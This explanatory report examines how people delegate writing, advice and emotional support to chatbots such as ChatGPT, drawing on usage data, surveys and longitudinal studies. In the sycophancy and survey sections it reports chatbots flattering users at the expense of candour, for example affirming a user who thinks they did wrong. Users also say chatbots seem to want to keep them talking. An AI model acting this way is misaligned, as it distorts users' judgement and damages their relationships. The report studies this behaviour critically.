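# Delegating writing, advice and emotional support to AI chatbots, and whether people can review that delegation

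## What it means to delegate to a chatbot and to review that choice

A general-purpose chatbot is an AI system that its maker offers for any kind of task. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to write fluent replies to whatever the user types. People use these systems to write code, look things up and plan trips. They also use them for more personal tasks, such as wording a difficult message, deciding what to do about a job or a partner, or getting through a bad night. In these personal cases, the chatbot does some of the writing, judging or consoling that a person would otherwise do alone or take to someone else. People seldom decide deliberately to hand this work over, and it is unclear how well they could review the arrangement if they tried.

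### A quarrel between sisters

Suppose a woman called Ruth has quarrelled with her sister. She writes an apology, finds it clumsy and asks a chatbot to polish it. The next time they fall out, she skips the draft, describes what happened and asks the chatbot to write the apology. The time after that, she asks whether she should apologise at all. Soon she is talking to the chatbot about the quarrel every night.

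Ruth is invented, but the literature includes similar cases. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a person who asks a chatbot for help with an apology text after a fight with a partner and reveals guilt while explaining the situation. The chatbot can then comfort the person as well as draft the text. The researchers argue that emotional support from general-purpose chatbots commonly begins this way, as a by-product of another task.

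At first, Ruth delegates only wording to the chatbot. When it writes the whole apology, it also chooses which faults she admits. When she asks it whether to apologise, she delegates the judgement of who wronged whom. In their nightly talks, she relies on it for comfort she might otherwise have sought from a friend or even her sister.

### Delegation, reliance and over-reliance

All four requests are cases of delegation, in which the chatbot does writing, judging or consoling that the person would otherwise do alone or take to another person. In organisations, delegating means more than dividing up work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result. Ruth can hand over the writing but not the responsibility, because her sister will hold her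 to the words.

Tomašev and his co-authors write about software agents that pass jobs to one another and to people, but several of the task characteristics they list also fit a family quarrel well. One is reversibility, which they illustrate by contrasting drafting an email with sending it. Ruth can harmlessly throw away a bad draft until she presses send. Another is verifiability, meaning how easy it is to tell whether the job has gone well. Ruth can easily see whether a sentence is clumsy, but if she takes advice not to apologise, she will never learn how the conversation would have gone if she had.

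A person can delegate research to a chatbot and still make the decision. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sums up this arrangement as "research this; I'll decide" and contrasts it with cases in which the belief itself comes from the chatbot. In the paper's example, a user asks how to raise a problem with a romantic partner, and the chatbot helps with the phrasing but adds that the partner was inconsiderate. The user adopts that view because of the reply, starts an argument based on it, and keeps treating it as true in later dealings with the partner. The paper treats belief offloading as a matter of degree, with the belief becoming more entrenched at each step. It is a conceptual paper and does not estimate how often this happens.

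Reliance means acting on the chatbot's output, for example by using its draft or following its advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind, and that one can occur without the other. Someone who has little trust in a chatbot may still send its draft because the message is due.

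Over-reliance is harder to define. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out a simple definition that research on AI-assisted decisions often uses. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is the ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart and act accordingly. Under this definition, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without relying on it appropriately, because she is merely complying.

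But that definition requires a correct answer to compare against, and an apology has none. Ibrahim and her co-authors acknowledge that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements, where there is no clear benchmark for "correct". They therefore also count undesirable delegation to a system as over-reliance. For personal matters, it works better to define over-reliance in a similarly broad way, as relying on a chatbot more than its quality, or the person's own considered aims, would justify. Including the person's aims introduces the standard of whether they would approve of the reliance after informed and unhurried thought, and that standard needs its own defence.

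The aims also matter because a habit can go wrong even when every instance of it goes well. Ibrahim and colleagues reserve "over-reliance" for failures of judgement in single instances and use "overdependence" for a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. Every apology the chatbot writes for Ruth may be good, and she may still have stopped working out for herself what she is sorry for.

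### The calculator and the pasted answer

Cognitive offloading, an older term from psychology, means giving a bounded task to something outside the head while keeping control of the reasoning around it. Setting a reminder is offloading, as *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes, and so is writing something down. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example, the calculator, to contrast two students. One multiplies on a calculator but still works out how to solve the problem and judges whether the result makes sense. The other copies the whole word problem into a chatbot and pastes back the solution without doing either.

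In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for the second student's behaviour, which is adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They compare it to delegation without oversight and report experiments in which people given a chatbot often accepted its wrong answers.

Polishing is close to the calculator case, because Ruth has already decided that she is sorry, and for what. When she asks whether to apologise, the same question could be either offloading or surrender, depending on what she does with the reply. She has offloaded a little thinking if she reads the considerations, argues with some of them and makes up her own mind the next day, but she has surrendered the judgement if she reads that she has nothing to apologise for and considers the matter closed.

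Asking a chatbot to write a whole apology looks like delegating only the writing, but people often find out what they think by writing it down. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* that when users ask for text, the system often also supplies the ideas and arranges them into an argument. Someone who meant to delegate the typing may therefore have delegated the thinking too, without any single moment of giving it up. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for chatbot users, focuses on these less dramatic cases, in which a person may lose reflective control without surrendering it outright.

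Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. A chatbot can flatter users even while contradicting what they say. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". They found that chatbots across 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also had 800 participants discuss a real past conflict with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version came away more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The models included GPT-4o, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the 49% figure may not apply to today's products. The experiment depends less on the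 age of the model, since it tested how people respond to flattery from a chatbot. For Ruth, this means the chatbot may be most agreeable when she would benefit most from being contradicted.

### When handing over is sensible

Of these terms, only over-reliance implies a fault. Offloading is not harmful in itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* draws on education research to argue that it becomes harmful when learners offload the work that a task is meant to teach them. This applies to arithmetic homework, which is meant to teach arithmetic, but not to a letter to the gas company, which few people would benefit from struggling to write.

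Some people have stronger reasons than convenience for delegating to a chatbot. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic ChatGPT users, found that they used it to break large tasks into steps so that they could start, and to turn a jumble of thoughts into clear text. One wrote of feeding in "the rambles of my autistic brain" and getting back something that made sense. Without the chatbot, a user like that may not write a letter at all.

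Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational", since in areas such as risk assessment a person may do best by deferring to a statistically superior system. But they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

An apology is a harder case than a gas bill. Part of its worth may lie in the apologiser having found the words, in which case even a flawless ghostwritten apology defeats the purpose. But people have long bought greeting cards with printed messages, and their relatives mostly don't mind. How much of the wording should be Ruth's own depends on what she wants the apology to do, so she can't decide that by judging the quality of the draft.

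### One window for every task

Chatbots differ from earlier tools in what they do, how reliable they are and which skills they replace. A search engine retrieves what others have written and leaves the reader to interpret and use it. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that a chatbot also generates and edits content, accepts requests in almost any form, and may answer the same request differently the second time. Few people worry about losing speed at mental arithmetic, because a calculator replaces one narrow skill and is nearly always right. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that neither reason applies to chatbots, because they are not yet reliably correct across everything people ask of them, and the abilities at risk, such as writing and critical judgement, support many others.

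Companion apps are a closer comparison. Products such as Replika and Character.AI are designed to offer social and emotional company, and people who open one generally know what they came for. Ruth opened her chatbot to fix a paragraph, but because it handles every task in one window, she could move from wording to advice to comfort by typing another sentence. With a calculator or a word processor, she would have had to go elsewhere for comfort, which would have given her at least a small occasion to ask whether she wanted to. Tankelevitch and colleagues make a related point about work. Designers of older automation, in driving for example, could study one setting and plan for its hazards, whereas users of a tool that does almost anything must each work out what to automate.

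Chatbots are also available when a quarrel hurts most, at hours when friends may be asleep or busy, and confiding in a chatbot carries less risk of embarrassment or of burdening someone. Shi and colleagues cite both as reasons why a request for information so easily turns into an emotional exchange.

A chatbot also replies like a person. Until recently, only people produced fluent, responsive language, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that readers perceive a mind behind it much as they see faces in clouds. Knowing that the other party is a computer may not stop this. The paper cites a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which participants who credited ChatGPT with knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely. The study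 shows only an association, but it hints that seeming competent does more than seeming warm to make people follow a chatbot's advice.

### Checking an output and reviewing the delegation

Tankelevitch and colleagues compare the user of a generative AI system to a manager with a team, who has to decide whether, when and how to delegate work and judge whether the result is good enough. Both tasks draw on metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking, but they require different knowledge. To judge a draft, users need a realistic sense of their own ability to spot its faults, while deciding whether to delegate requires some idea of how well they would manage alone and how the tool is affecting the way they work.

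People also check outputs and review delegation outside the office. Checking an output means judging whether a particular answer or draft is good enough to use. Reviewing the delegation means judging whether to hand over a kind of task at all, how much of it to hand over, and what effects this has over time.

| What Ruth asks for | Checking the output | Reviewing the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Polish my apology | Does it read better and still sound like me? | Do I want help whenever a message is hard to write? |
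| Write my apology | Is this what I want to say? | Should a chatbot be choosing what I own up to? |
| Tell me whether to apologise | Is this advice sound? | Is this the right place to take questions about my family? |
| Talk with me each night | Do I feel better? | Whom would I be talking to otherwise? |

Ruth could be scrupulous about the middle column and never get to the last one. She might read every draft twice, reject the stiff ones, correct the chatbot when it gets her sister wrong, and be happy with every message she sends. After a year, she has not written to her sister unaided and has not once considered whether she minds. More checking would not reveal this, because each check covers a single draft and the change is visible only across many. Conversely, a person might think carefully about her routine work emails, conclude that little depends on them, and from then on send the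 chatbot's versions half-read.

Seeing a draft on the screen also reminds people to check it, but they have no similar reminder to review their choice to delegate. People can mistake staying active for oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as programming), some participants kept prompting and approving while checking only whether the final result worked. One remarked that even a long interaction could be mindless. Another felt that AI made the work faster but that "my coding skills are getting rusty". Participants differed in whether they noticed that they had disengaged, and the same person could deliberately hand over evaluation in one situation and disengage without noticing in another.

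*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) also warns that workers may not notice that they are offloading. People can hardly review a delegation they have not noticed. The central questions about personal delegation are therefore whether people can see what they have handed to a chatbot, judge it by their own aims and take some of it back if they choose, and how much help they would need from tools or the chatbot's maker to do so.

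## How many people use chatbots for writing, advice and support

Companies can measure how common Ruth's habits are by counting the messages people send, and pollsters can do so by asking people what they do. In the counts, about 2% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection. In the polls, a quarter or a third of people report some use of this kind. These results are compatible because the counts measure a share of messages and the polls measure a share of people, and many people can each send a few such messages among many others.

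### What people type into ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and picked one message from each (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). To protect users' privacy, they used a language model instead of human readers to give each message one of 24 labels, with the ten messages before it as context. They grouped the labels into seven topics.

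Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together accounted for about 77% of use. Practical guidance stayed at roughly 29% throughout, while writing's share fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. People still sent more than three times as many writing requests at the end of that year as at the start, because total messages grew more than fivefold.

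In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to work on text they supplied, for example by editing, translating or summarising it. In the rest, they asked for new text.

Tutoring and teaching make up 36% of the "practical guidance" category, and general how-to advice another 30%. The rest includes creative ideas and questions about health, fitness and beauty. Ruth's question about whether to apologise fits better under "relationships and personal reflection", which accounted for 1.9% of all messages. Games and role play added 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues contrast these small shares with a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. That ranking drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles, where people probably write more about a chatbot consoling them than about one fixing their grammar.

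Consumer users sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If the 1.9% share for relationships and personal reflection held that month, about 50 million messages a day were on those topics.

The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting a piece of work such as an email, and "expressing" covers messages that do neither. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Asking and doing were level in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking had reached 51.6% and doing had dropped to 34.6%. The rise in asking doesn't necessarily mean that people are handing over more of their decisions, because the category also includes factual questions, such as who was president after Lincoln. The 11% isn't a measure of emotional support either, because expressing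 includes messages such as bare greetings.

Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Over that year, work messages more than tripled, while non-work messages grew eightfold. The researchers attribute the shift mainly to existing users changing their behavior, rather than to new users with different habits.

### The figures for 2026

OpenAI now publishes regular updates under the name Signals. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, and asking was still the largest category outside work. The October release covers a million consumer messages a month, from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through its 24 spreadsheets and reported these changes:

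| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the most common topic every month since March 2025. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five is now for looking things up, roughly the same share as for writing. Rijo also found that people use ChatGPT for chatting more than they did two years earlier, so the 1.9% figure from 2024–25 may now be too low.

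Personal use did not fall between June 2025, when Chatterji and colleagues put non-work messages at 73%, and September 2026, when the Signals figure was 67.8%. The two figures come from separate series. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) explains that OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, and the restated series starts lower, at 48.4%. Part of the gap may be due to sampling, because the 2025 study took one message from each conversation, whereas Signals samples individual messages, which gives long conversations more weight.

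Some of the fall in work use may also be due to people switching to company accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes those accounts and Codex, the firm's coding agent, and warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* notes that people who tried ChatGPT for work on their own accounts often persuaded their employers to buy company ones. After they switch, the data no longer include their work requests but may still include their personal ones. The data are therefore better evidence that personal use is large than that work use is shrinking.

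People also use chatbots at work for more than drafting. In the United States, making decisions is the most common work activity, at 21.6% of work requests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*. That figure probably includes a good deal of troubleshooting, because the categories come from a US government database of job activities that groups making decisions with solving problems.

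### What people report in surveys

A widely reported figure for emotional and social use is 27% of American adults who use the internet. It comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, had the polling firm YouGov interview 4,268 people online between 18 and 22 May 2026. A respondent counted as an "AI companion user" if he or she used a chatbot at least occasionally and had used AI in the past six months for any one of seven purposes:

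- amusement or entertainment
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices
- companionship when lonely
- discussing feelings
- roleplaying situations they might face
- romantic chat

The first item greatly changes what the 27% means. When Elon University announced the results in September 2026, it described this group as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, but someone who had only asked for a limerick would also have counted. Of the 1,000 companion users who completed the survey, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 38% for personal advice, 32% to discuss feelings and 20% when lonely. Multiplying these figures by 27% shows that about 10% of all adult internet users had asked AI for personal advice in the past six months, 9% had discussed their feelings with it and 5% had turned to it when lonely.

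Despite the label "companion", most people in the surveyed group use the same chatbot for personal matters as for everything else. Of them all, 83% had used ChatGPT and 64% Gemini, while 8% had used Character.AI, the best-known companion app on the list. Only 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording, even within the same questionnaire. In the list of recent uses, 32% of the group ticked "discussing feelings", but 50% of the same group agreed with the statement "I use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings". For loneliness, 20% ticked it in the list, while 38% agreed that they sometimes chatted with AI just to feel less alone. The statements set no time limit, and respondents tend to agree with poll statements, so the lower figures are probably safer estimates of recent use.

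*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes another study, by Dorit Hadar Shoval in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. It found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The share of all adults would be smaller, because the study counted only people who already use AI. Coping advice may also include minor requests, such as how to fall asleep before an exam.

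Companion use also varies by age. In the Elon survey, 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 counted as companion users, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over. These shares again include people who had used AI only for entertainment.

### Three per cent of conversations and a quarter of people

This example assumes that 100 people each have 40 conversations a month with a chatbot, and that 3% of those conversations are emotional. Forty is plausible because in July 2025, 700 million ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 110 a month each, which would make 40 conversations of just under three messages. The 3% is somewhat higher than the 1.9% in the ChatGPT data, to allow for some emotional conversations that the classifier put under other topics.

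The 100 people have 4,000 conversations between them, of which 120 are emotional. If a quarter of the people account for all 120, those 25 have about five each, or a little more than one a week. A count of conversations would then give 3%, and a survey of people would give 25%. Both would be correct, because the first is the share of conversations that are emotional and the second is the share of people who have them.

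The gap is even wider when a survey asks about the past six months, because someone who turned to a chatbot for support only once in that time would still answer yes.

The same 120 conversations could be divided among people in very different ways. They could come from four people who, like Ruth, talk to the chatbot every night, or from 24 people with one conversation each and one person with 96, about three a day. This distribution matters more for over-reliance than the choice between 3% and 25%. Anyone assessing dependence needs to know how many people talk to a chatbot nightly and whom they have stopped talking to, which neither an overall share of messages nor a yes-or-no question can measure.

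### What the counts and the surveys miss

A classifier that gives each message one label will miss distress that comes with another request. Suppose Ruth types that she feels sick about what she said to her sister and needs help with an apology. The classifier would probably label the message as personal writing and not record her guilt. Her later messages may get the right label, but only if she goes on to talk about the quarrel itself. If Shi and colleagues are right that much emotional support starts like this, the usage data are least reliable when people move from one kind of delegation to another.

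Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted chats from their sample, along with messages from users who had opted out of having them used for training, gave their age as under 18 or were not logged in. People may well be more likely to delete personal conversations than others. If so, the published share of personal messages is too low, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

Surveys can reach those people, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Few users could say how many times they asked a chatbot for advice last winter, or whether a conversation that began with a cover letter and turned personal counts as discussing their feelings. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, so some of them may also have been reluctant to confide in a pollster.

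Company data also cover only one product at a time. This is less of a problem for ChatGPT than for its rivals, because the firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). But people use different chatbots for different things. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. Anthropic's count of people seeking guidance from Claude may therefore not match what ChatGPT's users do. Nearly half of Elon's companion users regularly used more than one chatbot, so even a complete record from one company would show only part of what they had delegated.

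### Whether people think it helps

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. More of them thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than thought chatbots help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Opinions differed by age and race. The question was about other people, and many respondents had presumably never used chatbots for this kind of support themselves.

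People who have tried it judge it more favorably. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after using AI, and 16% said they felt worse. Asked about AI in general, 71% agreed that it gives them good advice. The respondents had all used it within six months, so the survey probably missed many people who found it useless and gave up. Feeling better is also weak evidence of good advice, given Cheng and colleagues' findings on flattery and people's willingness to make up after a quarrel.

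Few people who discuss personal matters with AI seem to want it to replace their friends. Among them, 59% would rather talk to friends or family, 11% would rather talk to AI, and 27% value both about equally. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI, 36% would not miss it at all and 24% would miss it a lot.

Many also had doubts about their chatbot. Thirty-five percent said it sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking. One in five had used AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent, so they had noticed that their use might need review but relied on the same kind of system to review it.

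## How one person's use spreads from task to task

Ruth first asked the chatbot for help with wording, then for judgement, then for comfort. Usage totals can't show how many people follow a path like hers, because the totals also change when new people join. Suppose ten people use a chatbot only for work email, and then ten newcomers start using it only to talk about their marriages. The share of personal use rises from zero to half, though nobody has changed what they use it for. To find out whether individuals delegate more over time, researchers have to follow the same people. Two teams have done this, with nearly opposite results.

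### Sticky habits on Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, between April and September 2024. They sampled about 250 people who were active on one day, about 250 who were active on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months so that most of the histories would begin with a first conversation.

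A language model labeled each conversation with one of nine purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and one of thirty subject areas. The researchers divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by only 6 to 10%, and the share of conversations in which the user's task looked complete rose by only 0 to 2%. People's conversations covered 10 to 30% fewer distinct purposes and subjects in the last quarter than in the first.

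Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did. Simple look-ups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced the group's changes to newcomers, who from the start behaved differently from earlier adopters. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within a person, and they too were present from early on. By this account, people who use Copilot heavily and make ambitious requests do so from the start rather than building up to it gradually.

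### Widening use among ChatGPT donors

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people they recruited in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The participants requested their records from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated them. The records run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain 825,000 turns, each consisting of one message and its reply. GPT-4o sorted the conversations, which the researchers grouped into 40 topics.

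The Shannon index measures how varied each person's use was. It rises when someone covers more topics or spreads conversations more evenly across them. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the index uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is like going from just under three equally common topics to between five and six.

The topics also became more personal. Conversations on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, were 33% more likely to be about health and 19% more likely to be about mental health than those on the older GPT-3.5. Programming's share halved. Before GPT-4o, around 40% of active donors treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month, and by mid-2025 nearly 70% did. These exchanges still made up only a small part of the average donor's use, rising from 5.7% to 9.1% of turns.

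### Why both results can hold

To qualify, donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded people who tried ChatGPT briefly and lost interest. The sample therefore favours people whose use grew. But heavy use alone can't explain the difference, because Copilot's heaviest users narrowed their range too. Length of time may matter more, since the donors had been active for almost two years on average, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson couldn't follow anyone for longer than six months.

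Most of the widening in the donors' use came after the Copilot records end. Chatterji and colleagues found something similar in ChatGPT's own totals, where the earliest group of users sent fewer messages during 2023 and their volume began to grow again only in late 2024. Messages per active user rose within every sign-up group, which the researchers attribute to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses. But these are group averages, which also rise when less active users leave.

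Copilot may also have led people to use it for a narrow range of tasks. In more than half of its conversations in early 2024, people were looking something up, and someone who opens a chatbot from a search page may keep using it as a search engine.

The labels could hide a change in how one person uses a chatbot. If Ruth used one to write an email to her manager in April and an apology to her sister in August, both could count as text generation. The subject label might or might not show the difference. Hicke and Tomlinson also acknowledge that people may change in different directions, in which case the changes cancel out in the average.

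The donor study also has weaknesses. Its curves show averages over calendar time for whichever donors were active, so donors who started late could account for some of the rise. People who have more conversations also tend to cover more topics, even if what they are willing to ask hasn't changed. In a sample of 50 conversations that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4o had identified the topic correctly 70% of the time.

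A person can also keep phrasing requests in the same few ways while making new kinds of request. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share them. Within about five sessions, regular users had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request, but they kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate of roughly two every three sessions. To count as new, a request only had to differ enough in its text from earlier ones, so a request for an essay on volcanoes might have counted as new after one for an essay on Rome. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's heaviest users, so they are a poor guide to how other people use chatbots.

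Most people probably keep using chatbots for tasks similar to the ones they started with, at least for the first few months, while a smaller group who stay for years expand to other kinds of tasks, especially since mid-2024. Ruth would belong to this smaller group, whose size is unknown.

### The records that would settle it

To settle the question, researchers would need complete histories from a random sample of everyone who ever signed up, including those who quit. They would also have to label the conversations in a way that separates work from personal life, and help with wording from help with judgement. They could then compare each person's later conversations with an equal number of their earlier ones.

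*Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) provides part of this data. It covers the full ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people, a total of 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. The donors were gig workers from a crowdsourcing platform, so they are not a cross-section of ChatGPT users.

Even perfect records of a person's chatbot use would not show why it spread from one task to another. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, notes that conversation logs capture natural behaviour well but aren't designed to diagnose its causes. Most logs also belong to the companies that run the chatbots.

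### Five ways one task could lead to another

Suppose that Ruth's use did widen. At least five things could have moved her along:

| Step | What it would look like for Ruth |
|---|---|
| A success | The polished apology goes down well, so she trusts the chatbot with more |
| A lower threshold for asking | She stops drafting first and types a line or two |
| A follow-up from the chatbot | It offers to help her plan what to say if her sister doesn't reply |
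| Stored memory | It already has the history of the quarrel, so she needn't explain |
| Habit | She opens it after every argument without thinking about it |

The best evidence on success comes from a Google DeepMind experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In it, 992 people discussed an assigned relationship topic with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Over the five days, participants rated the chatbot as more useful and competent, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. The day-to-day changes were small on every measure.

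After a week of asking a chatbot for advice, participants also found it more acceptable than before to seek care or friendship from one, and the largest shift was in their views on sharing intimate information. This comes close to showing that one kind of use leads to another, but the researchers chose the topics and paid people to come back, and no group went without a chatbot. The idea that a good result with one problem leads people to bring a different one unprompted is still conjecture.

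Some evidence suggests that people put less effort into asking over time. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a two-week trial of PAIR, a chatbot built for emotional support. People's opening accounts of what was troubling them got about 3.4% shorter each day, ending roughly a third shorter, while ratings of helpfulness rose slightly. The shorter messages may just mean that people had learned how much detail PAIR needed. People didn't use PAIR any more often, and the trial doesn't support the plausible idea that easier asking leads people to ask more often or about more things.

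Karnam and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT ended a reply with a question, a suggestion or a request for more information, and how often the user went along with it. ChatGPT did this in about 43% of turns, and users went along slightly more than 40% of the time. The share of conversations with at least one suggestion that the user followed rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards.

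That figure includes clarifying questions, so if ChatGPT asks how long the sisters have been out of touch and Ruth answers, she counts as having followed a suggestion, even though she hasn't moved to a new task. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases checked. Follow-ups became more common after GPT-4o, so the rise doesn't mean that people became more compliant. Conversations in which people followed a suggestion also grew longer. Following a suggestion may lengthen a conversation, but a long conversation offers more chances to follow one.

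Unlike in the other steps, the user doesn't have to think of the next task when the chatbot suggests a follow-up. Ruth might never have considered asking a chatbot to predict her sister's reaction, but once it offers, she only has to type "yes". Donors followed a suggestion in 42% of the conversations in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 25% of those in which they treated it as an adviser. So people seem most willing to accept when the conversation is most personal. How much further use the offers cause is unknown, because Karnam and colleagues could only observe them. A company could test this by withholding follow-ups from a random group of users and checking whether their range of tasks grew more slowly than other users' did.

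There is only weak evidence that a chatbot's memory causes a person's use to spread from task to task. ChatGPT saves details from a conversation when its software rates them as useful for later ones, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). Akbulut and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving one group a chatbot that received summaries of the previous days' conversations. That group felt no closer to the chatbot than people whose chatbot started afresh each day, and found it no more useful. The number of personal details they disclosed grew faster, though they didn't report opening up more. The study lasted five days, which is a short time to build up a shared history. A chatbot that has saved details about someone for two years might be much harder to leave, but this is conjecture.

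Habit is well documented in the way people write to chatbots. This is path dependence, in which an earlier choice makes the same choice more likely later. In Zhu and colleagues' data, people who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Some of them are simply polite, but the researchers still found a strong link after adjusting for lasting differences between people, though they say their data can't establish cause.

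Habit explains why Ruth would return to the chatbot with her next apology, but not why she would bring it something new. Habit may even hold people to their old tasks, as it seems to have done on Copilot. A change of model appears to loosen it. When 246 WildChat users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became varied again, much as it had been when they were beginners. New models might also prompt people to try new tasks. That would fit the timing of the donors' move to a wider range of tasks, but nobody has shown that new models caused it.

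Zhu and colleagues also found that people's phrasing differed most from their usual style when they wanted emotional or social support. So people like Ruth may well sense that they have started a different kind of conversation, even if they never decided to start one.

### What young adults say they hand over

Logs record what people asked but not what it meant to them. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues asked open-ended questions of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots.

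Participants understood dependence partly as using a chatbot for many different things. They described using one constantly and in every setting, using it to save time, and handing over the mental work of learning, making decisions, and dealing with feelings and other people. One had relied on AI completely to pass a maths class. Another used it "to just get it over with" when the information seemed unlikely to be useful later. The decisions ranged from where to eat to "work, health, and life decisions". Some used a chatbot to work out how they felt or to vent, and one used it to help console friends and family.

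Some participants used chatbots for more than one purpose. One asked a chatbot where to eat and also went to it for support when no one was around. Another felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first, and felt the same need when anxious. These combinations are consistent with use spreading from task to task, but the questionnaire had no question about which use came first.

People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, and said their use had "increased a lot". Session length didn't distinguish the two groups. Only five of the 74 gave companionship as a reason for their use. Of 15 chatbot design features, only validation of users' thoughts and feelings clearly separated the groups. The dependent group said it had somewhat increased their use.

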